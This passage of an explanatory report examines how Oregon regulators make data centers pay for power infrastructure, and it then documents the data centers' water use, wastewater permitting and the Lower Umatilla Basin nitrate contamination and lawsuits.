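An exit fee is also worth little if the customer can't pay it. PGE requires data centers to have a credit rating of at least A− from Standard & Poor's or A3 from Moody's, or to provide security such as a bond. But a company with a good rating today could be in financial trouble in 15 years. Data centers also pay a cash deposit worth two years of minimum transmission charges, but PGE returns it by the third year of service if they use enough of what they reserved, so it discourages speculative requests more than it protects against a customer failing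 late in the contract.

Customers could also pay before a data center opens. CUB told the PUC that PGE often puts local equipment into its rates about two years before the data center comes online. The commissioners replied that this might violate Oregon law, which lets utilities charge only for property they are using to provide service. They left the question for later rate cases.

### Pacific Power and Idaho Power

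Pacific Power proposed its own data center rules in October 2025 (PacifiCorp, *Advice 25-015*, 2025). In September 2026, it reached a settlement with PUC staff, CUB and environmental and community groups (The Corvallis Advocate, *Pacific Power and State Regulators Near Deal*, 2026). The PUC approved the settlement on November 13, and the rules take effect on January 1, 2027 (Megaw, *Oregon Orders Data Centers to Pay Their Own Power Costs*, 2026).

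Pacific Power will charge each new data center for its own costs instead of dividing growth costs among customer classes. The Oregon Public Utility Commission found that this better suited the utility's rural and scattered territory (*PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs*, 2026). A data center will pay for all the local lines, power plants, batteries and purchased power that Pacific Power needs to serve it, even if other customers also benefit from a new plant.

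Shared transmission lines are the main exception. A data center will pay for the share of a line it uses, so a 50 MW data center on a 100 MW line would pay half the cost. This is fair if other customers need the other half, but if Pacific Power built the line mainly for the data center, those customers could end up paying for capacity they don't need.

Contracts will last 10 to 30 years, with exit fees and a one-cent surcharge on the largest data centers, as at PGE. Pacific Power will also have to check every two years that each customer's credit or collateral is enough to cover its exit fee. This partly addresses the risk that a company's finances weaken after it signs. Oregon CUB considers the settlement the strongest yet from a for-profit utility, and says data centers will have to use power flexibly to help prevent blackouts.

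The rules mainly cover new data centers, so Pacific Power's households are unlikely to get a rate cut like the one at PGE. CUB accepted this because Pacific Power has only a few data centers now but many waiting to connect.

Idaho Power, the third investor-owned utility, doesn't have similar rules yet. In June, Moser and Stevens listed them only as something the PUC might address in a future case.

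### Data centers outside the Act

The POWER Act doesn't set a minimum contract length, take-or-pay percentage or exit fee for customers of consumer-owned utilities. Local utility boards set those terms.

Umatilla Electric Cooperative, Amazon's main local utility, makes large customers obtain and pay for their own power. This may protect other customers from power supply costs better than PGE's rules do. PGE estimates how much of its spending is due to growth and divides that amount among customer classes, and mistakes can leave households paying part of data centers' costs. At Umatilla Electric, a data center that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 is responsible for the extra power it bought.

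BPA supports this arrangement by denying data centers its lowest rates. It treats them as "new large single loads", which under federal law are generally facilities whose demand grows by 10 average megawatts or more within a year.

BPA's rule covers only wholesale power, so members still depend on the cooperative's contracts to make data centers pay for local lines and substations. If the cooperative builds a substation for 100 MW and the data center uses only 50, the contract determines who pays for the rest. Roger Gray says local utilities pass such risks to large customers, which is plausible because cooperatives answer to their members and have no shareholders to absorb a loss. But the PUC doesn't check the terms of these contracts.

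A mistake could also cost each Umatilla Electric member more than it would cost a PGE customer. PGE has about 963,000 customers, so an $83 million loss would come to about $86 each. Umatilla Electric serves only parts of three mostly rural counties, so the same loss would come to much more per member. Amazon's financial strength makes a default unlikely, but the company could still move its computing elsewhere after its contracts end.

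Consumer-owned utilities also do not have to apply the PUC's surcharge or its clean-energy queue. Those rules could encourage companies to build outside PGE's territory, where they would still compete for the region's power. The commissioners and CUB acknowledged this risk, but the PUC adopted the queue because it still had to enforce the state's emissions limits on the utilities it regulates.

### Google's criticism and the Minnesota law

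Ellen Zuckerman of Google told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee that the POWER Act was a "missed opportunity" compared with Minnesota's more collaborative model. Laws that Minnesota passed in 2025 require large data centers to cover their own costs and contribute to insulating low-income homes, and they link data center growth to clean energy. The state also extended a tax exemption for data center equipment but ended one for data centers' electricity bills.

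| | Minnesota | Oregon (PGE) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main size threshold | over 100 MW, with some measures for 5–99 MW | 20 MW |
| Contract length | 15 years | 10–30 years, depending on size |
| Minimum payment | 80% of capacity | 90% of capacity |
| Collateral and exit fees | yes | yes |
| Money for low-income homes | fee on large data centers | one cent per kWh at 100 MW or more |

By these measures, Oregon protects other customers more. A 100 MW data center in PGE's territory must pay for at least 90 MW for 18 years. Over the life of the contract, that is about 35% more capacity than 80 MW for 15 years. Pete Wyckoff, Minnesota's deputy commissioner of energy, said his state's terms were a compromise meant to protect customers while keeping Minnesota attractive to large companies. When a committee member asked whether other customers could still bear the remaining risk, Edith Bayer of the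 Oregon Department of Energy said the question needed more analysis.

Google's argument is stronger on supply, because its agreement with Xcel in Minnesota would add clean power as its data center grows, while a rule about dividing costs doesn't add any. But Oregon's special contracts allow similar deals, and the PUC encouraged companies to propose them. Google also has little direct experience of the Act, since a consumer-owned utility supplies its Oregon data centers. A lack of transmission lines would slow clean energy projects under either state's law.

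Portland General Electric (PGE) publicly supported the outcome. In its *PGE secures regulatory approval to ensure data centers pay for the growth* (2026), John McFarland called the order an important step toward balancing growth, reliability and affordability. The utility had proposed the new customer class and the formula for dividing growth costs. But it had opposed several of the toughest terms, including the 90% minimum, which it warned could deter data centers from coming to Oregon. It also argued that the clean-energy queue was illegal. Climate Solutions (2026), whose coalition supported both measures, praised the final rules as very strong safeguards.

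CUB also supports the rules, but its director, Bob Jenks, expects them at best to slow future increases. PGE's 1.3% cut came from dividing existing costs differently, which can't happen every year. The residential increase PGE is seeking for 2027 is about three times as large as that cut.

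## How much water do Oregon's data centers use?

The Oregon data centers with published figures use about 900 million gallons of water a year, roughly as much as ten large circles of irrigated crops. Google's site in The Dalles uses nearly half of that, which is about a third of the city's supply. The statewide total is unknown because some operators don't publish their water use.

### How cooling uses water

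Outside air is cool enough for Oregon's data centers for most of the year, but on hot days operators mainly choose between air-cooled chillers and evaporative cooling. Air-cooled chillers work like large air conditioners, using little water but a lot of electricity. Evaporative cooling carries heat away by evaporating water, which takes much less electricity. It works especially well in the dry air east of the Cascades, according to the Oregon Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Centers and Water Issues* (2026), a summary of its March session.

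Published figures for water use can mean either withdrawal, which is all the water a data center takes in, or consumption, which is the part that evaporates and can't be reused nearby. The water that doesn't evaporate usually goes to a city sewage plant. A water-cooled chiller system can evaporate up to 80% of the water it withdraws, according to *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026), a draft report that researchers at Oregon's public universities wrote for the committee.

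Cooling data centers with less water can take much more electricity. Using water on the hottest days cuts Amazon's peak electricity demand by 25–35%, according to *AWS Water Use in Oregon* (Schilz, 2026), a presentation by the company's water strategist. At that rate, a data center that would draw 100 MW with chillers alone would draw 65–75 MW with water. A ban on evaporative cooling, which South Carolina lawmakers have proposed, would save water but raise summer peaks in electricity demand. In the Northwest, the extra summer demand would do little to worsen the most dangerous power shortages, because those come in winter, when outside air is enough to cool data centers.

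### Water used to generate the power

Data centers also use water indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water for cooling, and reservoirs behind dams lose water to the air. Wind and solar farms use almost none. Nationally, generating electricity for data centers consumed about 211 billion gallons in 2023, compared with 17 billion gallons at the data centers themselves, according to an estimate cited by Cochran and colleagues.

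They also give a regional average of 2.51 gallons of water consumed per kWh. Meta's data centers in Prineville used 1,728 GWh in 2024, which works out to about 4.3 billion gallons, or 50 times what the site withdrew. But much of the regional average probably comes from reservoirs, which would lose about as much water without Meta. The effect of a new data center depends more on which power plants run or get built to serve it. A new gas plant, for example, would use more water than a wind farm.

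The university draft mistakenly gives a much higher figure for Prineville, 19 billion gallons. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) lists that figure as the total water associated with the electricity the whole company bought.

### Water use at the documented sites

| Data centers | Year | Water use (million gallons) | Main cooling method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, The Dalles | 2024 | 434 | Evaporative |
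| Amazon, Oregon | 2024 | 284 | Outside air, with water on hot days |
| Hillsboro, about 14 sites | 2025 | 111 | Mostly closed-loop |
| Meta, Prineville | 2024 | 87 | Outside air, with some evaporative |

These add up to 916 million gallons, with two gaps: the years differ, and operators such as Apple in Prineville are missing.

Cochran and colleagues say Meta's Prineville site consumed about 70 million gallons of water in 2024. Meta reported withdrawing 328 million liters (87 million gallons) there, and the researchers assumed that 80% evaporated. The share across all of Meta's data centers was about 72%, which would put Prineville's consumption at about 62 million gallons, so their estimate is reasonable. Seventy million gallons (265 million liters) divided by 1,728 million kWh is about 0.15 liters consumed per kWh. Counting all the water withdrawn, the figure is 0.19 liters.

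Water use doesn't have to rise with electricity use. Between 2020 and 2024, electricity use at the Prineville site grew to two and a half times its 2020 level, while water withdrawal fell by about a quarter. But withdrawal jumped 82% between 2023 and 2024, so a single year can be misleading.

Google received 434.4 million gallons of water from the city of The Dalles in 2024, according to city records cited in *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026). The university draft gives 361 million gallons for that year, but its footnotes cite Meta's report, which has no figures for Google. Both figures could be correct if 361 million gallons is the amount Google consumed, which would be 83% of what the city supplied. The ratio was similar in 2021, when Google reported consuming almost 275 million gallons and the city supplied 355 million.

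By the university researchers' figures, Google's data centers in The Dalles consume about five times as much water as Meta's in Prineville, with less than a quarter of the floor space. The cooling method probably explains much of the difference. The researchers could not find Google's electricity use in The Dalles, so its water use per kWh there is uncertain.

Amazon's data centers account for about 11% of the water that the City of Umatilla produces, 4% at the Port of Morrow and 3% in Hermiston, according to Schilz. He says Amazon uses 0.16 liters of water per kWh of computing in Oregon, 70% below the North American average. If that ratio and the 284 million gallons cover the same water, Amazon's servers in Oregon used about 6.7 TWh in 2024. That would be more than half of the roughly 10.9 TWh implied for all the state's data centers that year, which is plausible because Amazon runs most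 of the largest campuses.

Data centers in Hillsboro used 1.76% of the city's water in 2025, less than a single solar panel factory once used, according to the city's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026). Most have closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water and need only occasional flushing. If their water use grew by 80%, in line with the planned growth in western Oregon's data center space, it would still be only about 3% of the city's current water use.

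These figures are all far below the 5 million gallons a day that Senator Wyden's office cited for a large data center. Google's sites in The Dalles, the largest documented water users in the state, averaged 1.19 million.

### The statewide share

Farms use far more of Oregon's water than data centers do. Irrigation accounts for 78% of the state's water use, and public water supply, which includes homes, shops and industry, accounts for 9%, according to state figures given by Cochran and colleagues. Nearly all data centers get their water from public systems, so their use is part of that 9%.

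Amazon compares its water use to that of a crop circle, the area that one rotating sprinkler irrigates. A 125-acre circle in eastern Oregon consumes about 92 million gallons a year, if each acre receives 2.25 feet of water, as Amazon assumes. One new Amazon campus would use 22 million gallons a year, about a quarter of that. The committee's summary mistakenly applies the comparison to Amazon's total use, which is closer to that of three circles. All the sites in the table together use as much water as ten circles.

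Even if water use grew as fast as electricity use is forecast to grow, it would reach only about 1.6 billion gallons, or 18 circles, by 2030. Concern about water is therefore strongest in particular towns and seasons.

### Summer demand and full rivers

Data centers need the most cooling water in summer, when Oregon's supply is tightest. Amazon uses almost all of its water between June and August, so its daily use in those months is about four times its annual average. Its share of Umatilla's water must be well above 11% in summer, unless the rest of the city's demand also quadruples.

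Peak demand also determines how large pipes and treatment plants must be. Amazon says it needs cooling water for only about 7% of the year, the equivalent of about 26 days. If its Umatilla data centers drew their 59 million gallons only during that time, they would need about 2.3 million gallons a day, more than the 1.5 million the city produces on an average day. Storage tanks could lower that peak, but a small annual total can still require a lot of equipment. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that US data centers could need 697–1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030 if they keep using water at the 2024 rate. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day.

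Oregon has already allocated most of its summer river water. State law gives priority to the oldest water rights, so in a dry year the holders of newer rights have to stop drawing water first. Many rivers, especially in the east, have no summer water left for new rights, and some aquifers are shrinking. A data center would therefore struggle to get its own right, and most buy water from a city or port that already has one.

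Most holders of a new water right must put the water to use within five to seven years, but a city can take decades to use its full right. If a data center suddenly leads a city to use more of an old right, farms with newer rights may get less, even though the city stays within its legal share. Many of the rights that keep water in streams for fish are also fairly new. The Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission told the committee that water use that is small statewide can still severely affect one stream or aquifer.

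In the Deschutes Basin, which includes Prineville, new groundwater users must first offset their pumping by arranging for more water to stay in the rivers. Prineville did this by securing the release of up to 5,100 acre-feet a year from a reservoir (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). The release is about 19 times Meta's withdrawal, but it also covers the city's other growth. River water released in one place also may not make up for pumping in another.

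### The Dalles

The Dalles has about 16,200 residents, and Google has been there since 2006. The company's share of the city's water has grown quickly.

| Year | Water supplied to Google (million gallons) | Share of city use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2024 | 434 | about a third |
| 2025 | about 550 | 40% |

The 2025 figures come from Daily Tidings' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles' Water in Oregon* and are less certain than the earlier ones, which come from city records.

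#### The fight over Google's water records

For years, residents of The Dalles could not find out how much water Google used. In November 2021, the city council approved a deal to supply water to two new data centers without revealing the amount, according to *The Dalles approves controversial water deal with Google* (Parks, 2021). The Oregonian had requested the company's water records, and the city was suing to keep them private as a trade secret. Google contributed more than $100,000 to the lawsuit, according to *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022). The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the records.

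Google's Ben Townsend later told OPB that the company had been trying to protect the physical security of critical sites. Publishing an annual water total seems unlikely to threaten that security, and Google now publishes such totals. City officials told the advisory committee that the secrecy had damaged public trust.

#### The plan for a larger reservoir

The Dalles gets about 80% of its water from the Dog River and other surface sources on Mount Hood. The city wants to raise a dam and expand its reservoir from about 900 to 3,000 acre-feet by roughly 2040. The added storage would hold about 680 million gallons, more than one and a half times what Google used in 2024.

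National forest surrounds the reservoir, so the city has asked Congress for 150 acres of it. As of January 2026, the House had passed the bill and a Senate committee was considering it, according to *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026). If the city owned the land, it could expand the reservoir without the federal environmental review it would otherwise need. Environmental groups worry about threatened salmon and steelhead, which depend on cold water from the Hood River basin. From August to November, the city has to leave only 0.5 cubic feet of water per second in the Dog River.

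City officials deny that the expansion is for Google. Ehrlich confirmed that the city has planned a larger reservoir since 1991, long before the company arrived. The city's 2024 water plan also includes an unnamed industrial customer that would need about a million gallons a day, and the former public works director, Dave Anderson, says that customer isn't Google either.

But in 2020, the city told federal officials that its reservoir was large enough for at least another ten years. Google announced two more data centers in 2021 and paid for studies of what the water system would need. The reservoir the city now wants is about 50% larger than the one in its 2006 plan. The city's population has grown by only 12% since 2012, and Google accounts for more than half of the growth in water use, judging by its share in each year. Without Google, the city could probably have waited longer to expand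 or built less, though officials may not have planned the expansion for the company.

#### Groundwater and water bills

The city's other source is an aquifer that the state declared a critical groundwater area in 1959, after water levels fell sharply. Levels stabilized after an aluminum smelter closed in 2000. Google bought the smelter's land and in 2021 gave the city part of its water rights, along with $28.5 million of wells, tanks and pumps. Google says this gives the community over 100 million gallons a year beyond what the company's expansion needs.

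Google has also said that its 2021 consumption was just over half of the groundwater the smelter used at its peak, but that figure includes only the water that evaporated. In 2021 the city supplied Google with about two thirds as much water as the smelter used at its peak, and in 2024 about four fifths, although much of Google's water may come from the river rather than groundwater.

Google pays the same water rates as other customers. Officials told the committee that Google's payments held the 2025 rate increase to 7% instead of 35%. Even so, the city's plan forecasts that residential rates will rise 99% by 2036. The plan calls for about $260 million of work over 20 years, including the reservoir, and projects that revenue from Google will cover almost a quarter.

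### Why Oregon has no statewide total

Oregon tracks water mainly by who holds the right to it. Cities that have not fully used their water rights must report to the state how much each class of customer uses, but they don't have to name their largest customers. A data center's use is therefore included in a total for industry or commerce. Secrecy agreements like those in Umatilla and Morrow counties make it harder to get the figures another way.

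Most of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure and records requests. Cochran and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft, dated March 18, 2026, that Amazon did not report its water consumption. Nine days later, Amazon gave the committee its Oregon figures. In June it announced that its data centers had used 2.5 billion gallons worldwide in 2025 (Day and Ma, 2026, *Amazon Says Its Data Centers Use 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water*). Companies can also choose which numbers to release, and a company that uses little water per kWh can still use a lot in total.

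A 2025 bill, House Bill 3698, would have required Oregon data centers to report their water and electricity use every quarter, but it did not pass. The advisory committee's final recommendations, delivered on December 2, include detailed reporting of water use, according to Focal News. Other states have taken different approaches:

- Texas regulators are requiring data centers to report their direct water use, cooling technology and energy sources in 2026.
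- A California bill would require monthly reports to the state's energy commission.
- A Georgia bill would stop local governments from signing agreements that keep data centers' water and energy use secret.
- Minnesota requires state agencies to coordinate their permits for data centers that consume more than 100 million gallons a year.

A threshold like Minnesota's would include Google in The Dalles but not Meta in Prineville or a typical new Amazon campus, even though several campuses could share one city's supply. Annual totals also would not show the summer peak. Monthly figures for withdrawal and consumption would be more useful to a city deciding whether it can serve another data center.

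### What the companies offer in return

Data center companies reply that they pay for water systems that benefit everyone, and that they restore water to rivers.

Amazon says it has spent $256 million on water infrastructure in eastern Oregon and committed another $140 million. New treatment plants will let Umatilla and the Port of Morrow take more of their water from the Columbia River instead of wells. The plants at the port will be able to treat 10 billion gallons a year, about three times what the port produces now and far more than Amazon's 136 million. Drawing less from wells could protect the aquifers, but the added capacity also makes room for more data centers and other industry. Water systems can last 50–60 years, while companies may plan a data center for only 15–20. If a data center closes or switches to a cooling system that needs less water, a city's other customers may have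 to pay to maintain equipment they don't need.

Hermiston is using $18 million from Amazon to deal with the summer peak. The city is building a system to pump treated Columbia River water underground in winter and recover it in summer. Cochran and colleagues report that it will store an extra 3 billion gallons over 25 years for residents, farmers and fish, an average of 120 million a year. Amazon used 48 million gallons from the city's water supply system in 2024. As of March 2026, the city had only just received approval to start injecting water.

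"Water positive" pledges are harder to judge. They commit a company to returning more water than it uses, generally by 2030, through projects such as restoring streams or fixing leaks in irrigation canals.

- **Amazon** expects a project on Birch Creek, in the Umatilla River basin, to restore 325 million gallons from 2026, more than all its Oregon data centers used in 2024. The extra flow should help salmon there, but it doesn't refill an aquifer near Boardman.
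- **Google** replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of the fresh water it consumed worldwide, according to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Its water use reached a record that year, Axios reported in *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), which makes it harder to catch up.
- **Meta** promises to restore twice what it consumes in regions with high water stress and an equal amount in those with medium stress, according to Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025). LimnoTech's *Volumetric Water Benefits* (2025), a report for the company, groups Prineville with a data center in Kuna, Idaho, under the Columbia River. In a basin that large, a project could count toward the pledge without helping Prineville.

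In 2024, Meta restored about twice as much water as its data centers and offices consumed directly. But it restored less than the total when the water used to generate its electricity is included, even after Meta's own adjustment for the renewable energy it buys. No state or local policy in Oregon sets rules for where water restoration projects should be or what they should count. The conservation group Trout Unlimited told the committee that companies should first avoid harm, then reduce it, and then make up for what remains in the same area.

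Recycled water could reduce the need for fresh water, and data centers in some other states already cool with treated wastewater. In Oregon, most still use drinking water, and Hillsboro requires its data centers to. Hermiston is working with DEQ on a system to reuse some of the water its data centers discharge, possibly in irrigation canals, but had not finished it by March.

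## What happens to the water that data centers discharge?

Most of Oregon's data centers send their used cooling water to a city or port treatment system, where it mixes with wastewater from homes and factories, so it is hard to tell what any one data center adds. The most serious water pollution near the state's data centers is nitrate in household wells in Morrow and Umatilla counties. Farms cause most of it. Data centers probably contribute a small share, although they are not counted separately in the published estimates.

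### Who holds the permit

DEQ issues two kinds of permits to facilities that discharge wastewater themselves. A federal Clean Water Act permit covers discharges to rivers and other surface water, and a state permit covers discharges to land. Small discharges can use a general permit, which has standard terms for similar facilities. Larger ones need an individual permit that DEQ writes for one site. Kucinski gave the committee the dividing lines:

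| Where the water goes | General permit | Individual permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land | up to 25,000 gallons a day | more than 25,000 |
| Surface water | up to 500,000 gallons a day | more than 500,000 |

If a new Amazon campus used its annual 22 million gallons entirely in the three summer months and 80% evaporated, it would discharge about 48,000 gallons a day. The campus would need an individual permit to spread this water on land, but the volume would be low enough to discharge to a river under a general permit.

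Many data centers need neither permit because they discharge into a city sewer. Kucinski listed six cities with data centers on their sewers: Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla. In these cities, the operator of the treatment plant holds the DEQ permit and sets rules for its industrial customers through a pretreatment program. DEQ approves these programs, under which operators can issue permits, inspect sites and sample wastewater.

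Clean Water Services, the sewer agency in Washington County, requires an industrial permit from facilities that produce at least 25,000 gallons of wastewater a day or discharge pollutants of concern, according to its *Data Centers FAQs*. Hillsboro's data centers each took in an average of about 22,000 gallons a day in 2025, so a typical one would fall below the volume threshold even if none of its water evaporated. The agency also lacked a complete list of data centers. In March 2026 it began searching business licenses and online directories for any that had not reported themselves, according to its *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2026).

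A new data center can also require a change to a city's wastewater permit. The city's treatment plant has a fixed capacity, and its permit limits the pollutants and heat it can release. If a data center sends more warm or salty water than the plant can treat within those limits, the city may have to expand the plant, make the company treat its water first, or ask DEQ for new permit terms. This is why Kotek's October letter also covered city and county wastewater permits. In some recent proposals, the company would own the land and the treatment system while the city held the permit. DEQ doesn't oppose these arrangements, but they raise legal questions that take time to resolve.

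A company applying for its own Clean Water Act permit has to report the chemicals in its wastewater. Cochran and colleagues explain that a city instead reports the combined discharge from its plant. They found little specific information on what data centers discharge. In the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Session 2* (2026), Kucinski said he knew of no universal requirement to test data center wastewater. He also said some companies were reluctant to tell DEQ where their water came from, how often they recirculated it and what they added to it. DEQ can't finish its review without those details, so withholding them can delay a company's permit.

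### How evaporation concentrates pollutants

When water evaporates, the salts and minerals dissolved in it stay behind. Data centers with evaporative cooling may recirculate the same water 3–10 times, and the salts and minerals become more concentrated each time. Operators then drain some of the water, known as blowdown, and replace it with fresh water.

The table shows what would happen to a hypothetical 100 gallons of water containing 5 milligrams of nitrate per liter. The figures were not measured at a data center.

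| Share that evaporates | Water left (gallons) | Nitrate (milligrams per liter) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 80% | 20 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 50 |

The federal limit for nitrate in drinking water is 10 milligrams per liter. That limit doesn't apply to wastewater, but a high concentration is a concern if the wastewater can seep into an aquifer that people drink from.

The few actual figures are consistent with this calculation. If Google's data centers in The Dalles took in 434 million gallons in 2024 and consumed 361 million, they discharged about 73 million gallons, or about 200,000 a day. Minerals in that water would be about six times as concentrated as in the city's supply.

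There are also nitrate readings for PDX90, an Amazon data center in Boardman that uses city drinking water. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action described them in an interview published in *As new data centers are headed to Eastern Oregon* (Hernandez, 2026). Water going into PDX90 in July 2025 had 4.26 milligrams of nitrate per liter, and water coming out a month later had about five times as much, roughly 21. One would expect this increase if about 80% of the water evaporated, but Lay acknowledged that the two readings may not come from the same water.

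Lay said Amazon's position is that it adds no nitrate. That can be true even if the concentration rises, because the total amount of nitrate can stay the same, as it does in every row of the table. The total matters more to a crop than the concentration, since a farmer can dilute concentrated wastewater with ordinary irrigation water. Groundwater is at risk when a field gets more nitrogen than its crops can take up.

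### Nitrate in the Lower Umatilla Basin

This has happened for decades in the Lower Umatilla Basin, beneath northern Morrow and Umatilla counties. About 1,300 household wells draw on it in Morrow County alone, and many of their users are Latino or have low incomes, according to InvestigateWest's *Port of Morrow continued to pollute after January fine*. Nitrate is especially dangerous for infants, and long-term overexposure can lead to cancer and thyroid disease, according to OPB's *Lamb Weston latest to settle in NE Oregon groundwater pollution case* (2026). When the advisory committee heard a claim that people in the area had died from nitrate contamination, a committee member replied that the Oregon Health Authority had not identified nitrate as the direct cause of those deaths.

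Some residents didn't know about the problem until recently. Michael Pearson drank from his well for 30 years before a test in 2022 found more than four times the federal limit. James and Silvia Suter found nearly four times the limit in theirs. That was nearly five times the level when they bought their home in 1999, so their water was probably within the limit then, at around 8 milligrams per liter.

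The nitrate contamination is older than the data centers. Officials decided more than 30 years ago that they had to stop it, according to InvestigateWest's *Water contamination worsened as DEQ went easy on Port of Morrow*. Amazon opened its first large data center in Morrow County in 2011, according to WaterWatch's *How Oregon’s Data Center Boom is Supercharging a Water Crisis*. Nitrate levels have kept rising since then. A state report found that they became notably worse over ten years but did not clearly identify the sources, according to OPB's *Oregon’s nitrate ground pollution became notably worse in past 10 years* (2025). The increase coincided with Amazon's growth, but that doesn't show that data centers caused it.

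#### The Port of Morrow's wastewater

Data centers are connected to the nitrate problem mainly through the Port of Morrow, which runs an industrial park near Boardman. The port collects wastewater from food processors, storage facilities and data centers and sends it to farms, which use it to irrigate and fertilize their fields. The port's DEQ permit limits how much nitrogen it can apply and how much nitrate and moisture the soil can contain beforehand.

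Crops take up much of the nitrogen during the growing season but little in winter, so water can then carry the nitrate down to the aquifer. The Oregon Capital Chronicle found that the port spread too much wastewater in winter for years instead of paying for enough treatment and storage. DEQ could have required the port to remove nitrogen first but did not, and for years it imposed no penalties. InvestigateWest attributed this to budget and staff cuts and to powerful political and economic interests.

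DEQ has since become stricter, with one major exception:

- **2022.** DEQ fined the port in January, then raised the penalty to $2.1 million after finding more violations, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Columbia River Oregon Port Fined $2.1 Million By State For Nitrate Violations*. Morrow County declared an emergency over its groundwater.
- **2023–2024.** The port violated its permit hundreds of times in the last two months of 2023. It said a $500 million upgrade would give it enough storage to stop winter spreading, according to OPB's *Oregon DEQ levies more fines on Port of Morrow* (2024). In April 2024 it received penalties of $727,050, according to a permit notice from Oregon DEQ.
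- **January 2025.** Kotek allowed the port to exceed its permit, saying that jobs could otherwise be at risk.
- **September 2025.** DEQ fined the port again while the upgrade was on track for completion, as Figueroa (2025), in *Oregon DEQ again fines Port of Morrow for wastewater violations*, reported. DEQ expected winter spreading to end by November 1.

#### How much comes from data centers

Fertilizer on irrigated farmland accounts for about 70% of the contamination, and dairy and cattle farms for about 20%, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin. Food processing operations that irrigate with wastewater, including the port's, account for about 5%. Septic systems and other sources make up the rest. Federal permits don't cover most of the farm pollution because Congress exempted farmers from the Clean Water Act in 1977.

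Amazon's cooling water makes up about 8% of the wastewater that the port sends to farms, according to Cochran and colleagues. If it also carried 8% of the nitrate in that wastewater, and the port was responsible for the entire 5%, Amazon's water would account for about 0.4% of the basin's nitrate. The true share through the port is probably lower, because food processing wastewater is rich in nitrogen and the 5% includes other facilities. Some of the nitrate in Amazon's water also came from the basin's groundwater originally.

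This estimate leaves out any Amazon wastewater that doesn't go through the port, and a well near the port's fields could be affected much more than the basin as a whole. Amazon's contribution could also grow. Lay said about 20 Amazon campuses or clusters were open, under construction or planned in the area. Jim Doherty, a rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, told OPB he worried the company's water use would make the nitrate problem worse.

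#### The lawsuit and the settlements

In February 2024, Pearson, the Suters and two other residents sued the port and several businesses in federal court. Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million in a deal reached in March 2026, followed by Madison Ranches in August ($6.2 million) and the potato processor Lamb Weston in November ($25 million). None admitted guilt. OPB gives a total of more than $42 million, but the three amounts add up to $51.7 million. Most of the money will help well users install filters, drill deeper or pay for city water.

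Amazon's payment is about 40% of that total, far more than its estimated share of the pollution. The amount is weak evidence of how much nitrate came from data centers, because companies settle for many reasons, including legal costs and the risk of losing a trial. Amazon has denied contributing to the contamination.

OPB's *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* (2026) reported that nitrate-laden wastewater from the port flowed to Amazon's data centers, where cooling concentrated the nitrate further. This doesn't match Lay's account that PDX90 gets drinking water from the city. Both could be true if the article meant that the port's wastewater had seeped into groundwater that supplies other data centers.

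The remaining defendants include the port, two large farm businesses, the food processor Columbia River Processing and PGE. They also dispute who is responsible. Before Lamb Weston settled, it accused two other food processors of contributing to the pollution, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon food processor points fingers in nitrate pollution lawsuit* (2026).

A three-week jury trial is due to start on May 3, 2027. OPB reported that in June the judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected residents of the two counties. That ruling may have been narrower than reported, because the plaintiffs were still filing arguments for class status in late October, according to their law firm's case page (Hagens Berman, *Oregon Groundwater Contamination Class-Action Lawsuit*, 2024). The trial could produce better evidence about where the nitrate came from, but less about data centers now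 that Amazon has settled.

### Heat, metals and treatment chemicals

Nitrate is mainly a problem where the water supply already contains it. DEQ's other concerns could arise at any data center that cools with water.

DEQ staff told Cochran and colleagues that temperature and trace metals are the most important things to monitor to protect fish and human health. Salmon need cold water, and cooling water leaves a data center warmer than it came in, so a city treatment plant may have to cool it before releasing it to a river. Metals can come from the cooling equipment, because some cleaning chemicals make the water alkaline enough to strip metal from pipes. Clean Water Act permits already regulate heat and metals, but a city can plan for them only if it knows what a data center will discharge.

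Data center operators also add chemicals to prevent microbes, corrosion and mineral deposits. Many of these may be harmless to people and wildlife at the levels discharged but still disrupt a sewage plant. Sewage plants use bacteria to remove pollutants, and the bacteria can die or wash out if the incoming water is too alkaline or has too few nutrients. Cooling water can have too few nutrients even when its minerals are concentrated. Sewage plant operators call the result a plant upset, and it can take several weeks to fix. In the meantime, the plant may release poorly treated sewage.

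Small towns are at greater risk because a data center can supply a large share of their wastewater. Cochran and colleagues contrast The Dalles, where that share can be large, with Hillsboro, where data centers send their water to a much bigger regional system. They do not report any case of an Oregon data center disrupting a treatment plant. They suggest national research, a monitoring study or long-term reporting to find out what the wastewater contains.

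Environmental groups are more worried. Kelly Campbell of Columbia Riverkeeper told the advisory committee that rivers are already close to their temperature limits. Campbell also listed heavy metals and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, among the possible pollutants. Trout Unlimited is concerned about fish habitat but said it is hard to prove that data centers have harmed fish because many projects are recent.

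### Salmon and treaty rights

For tribes along the Columbia, these risks add to the damage dams have already done. Treaties from 1855 protect the right of the Yakama, Warm Springs, Nez Perce and Umatilla tribes to fish at their traditional sites, including those outside their reservations. That right is worth little if there are few salmon to catch, and many runs are far below their historic size.

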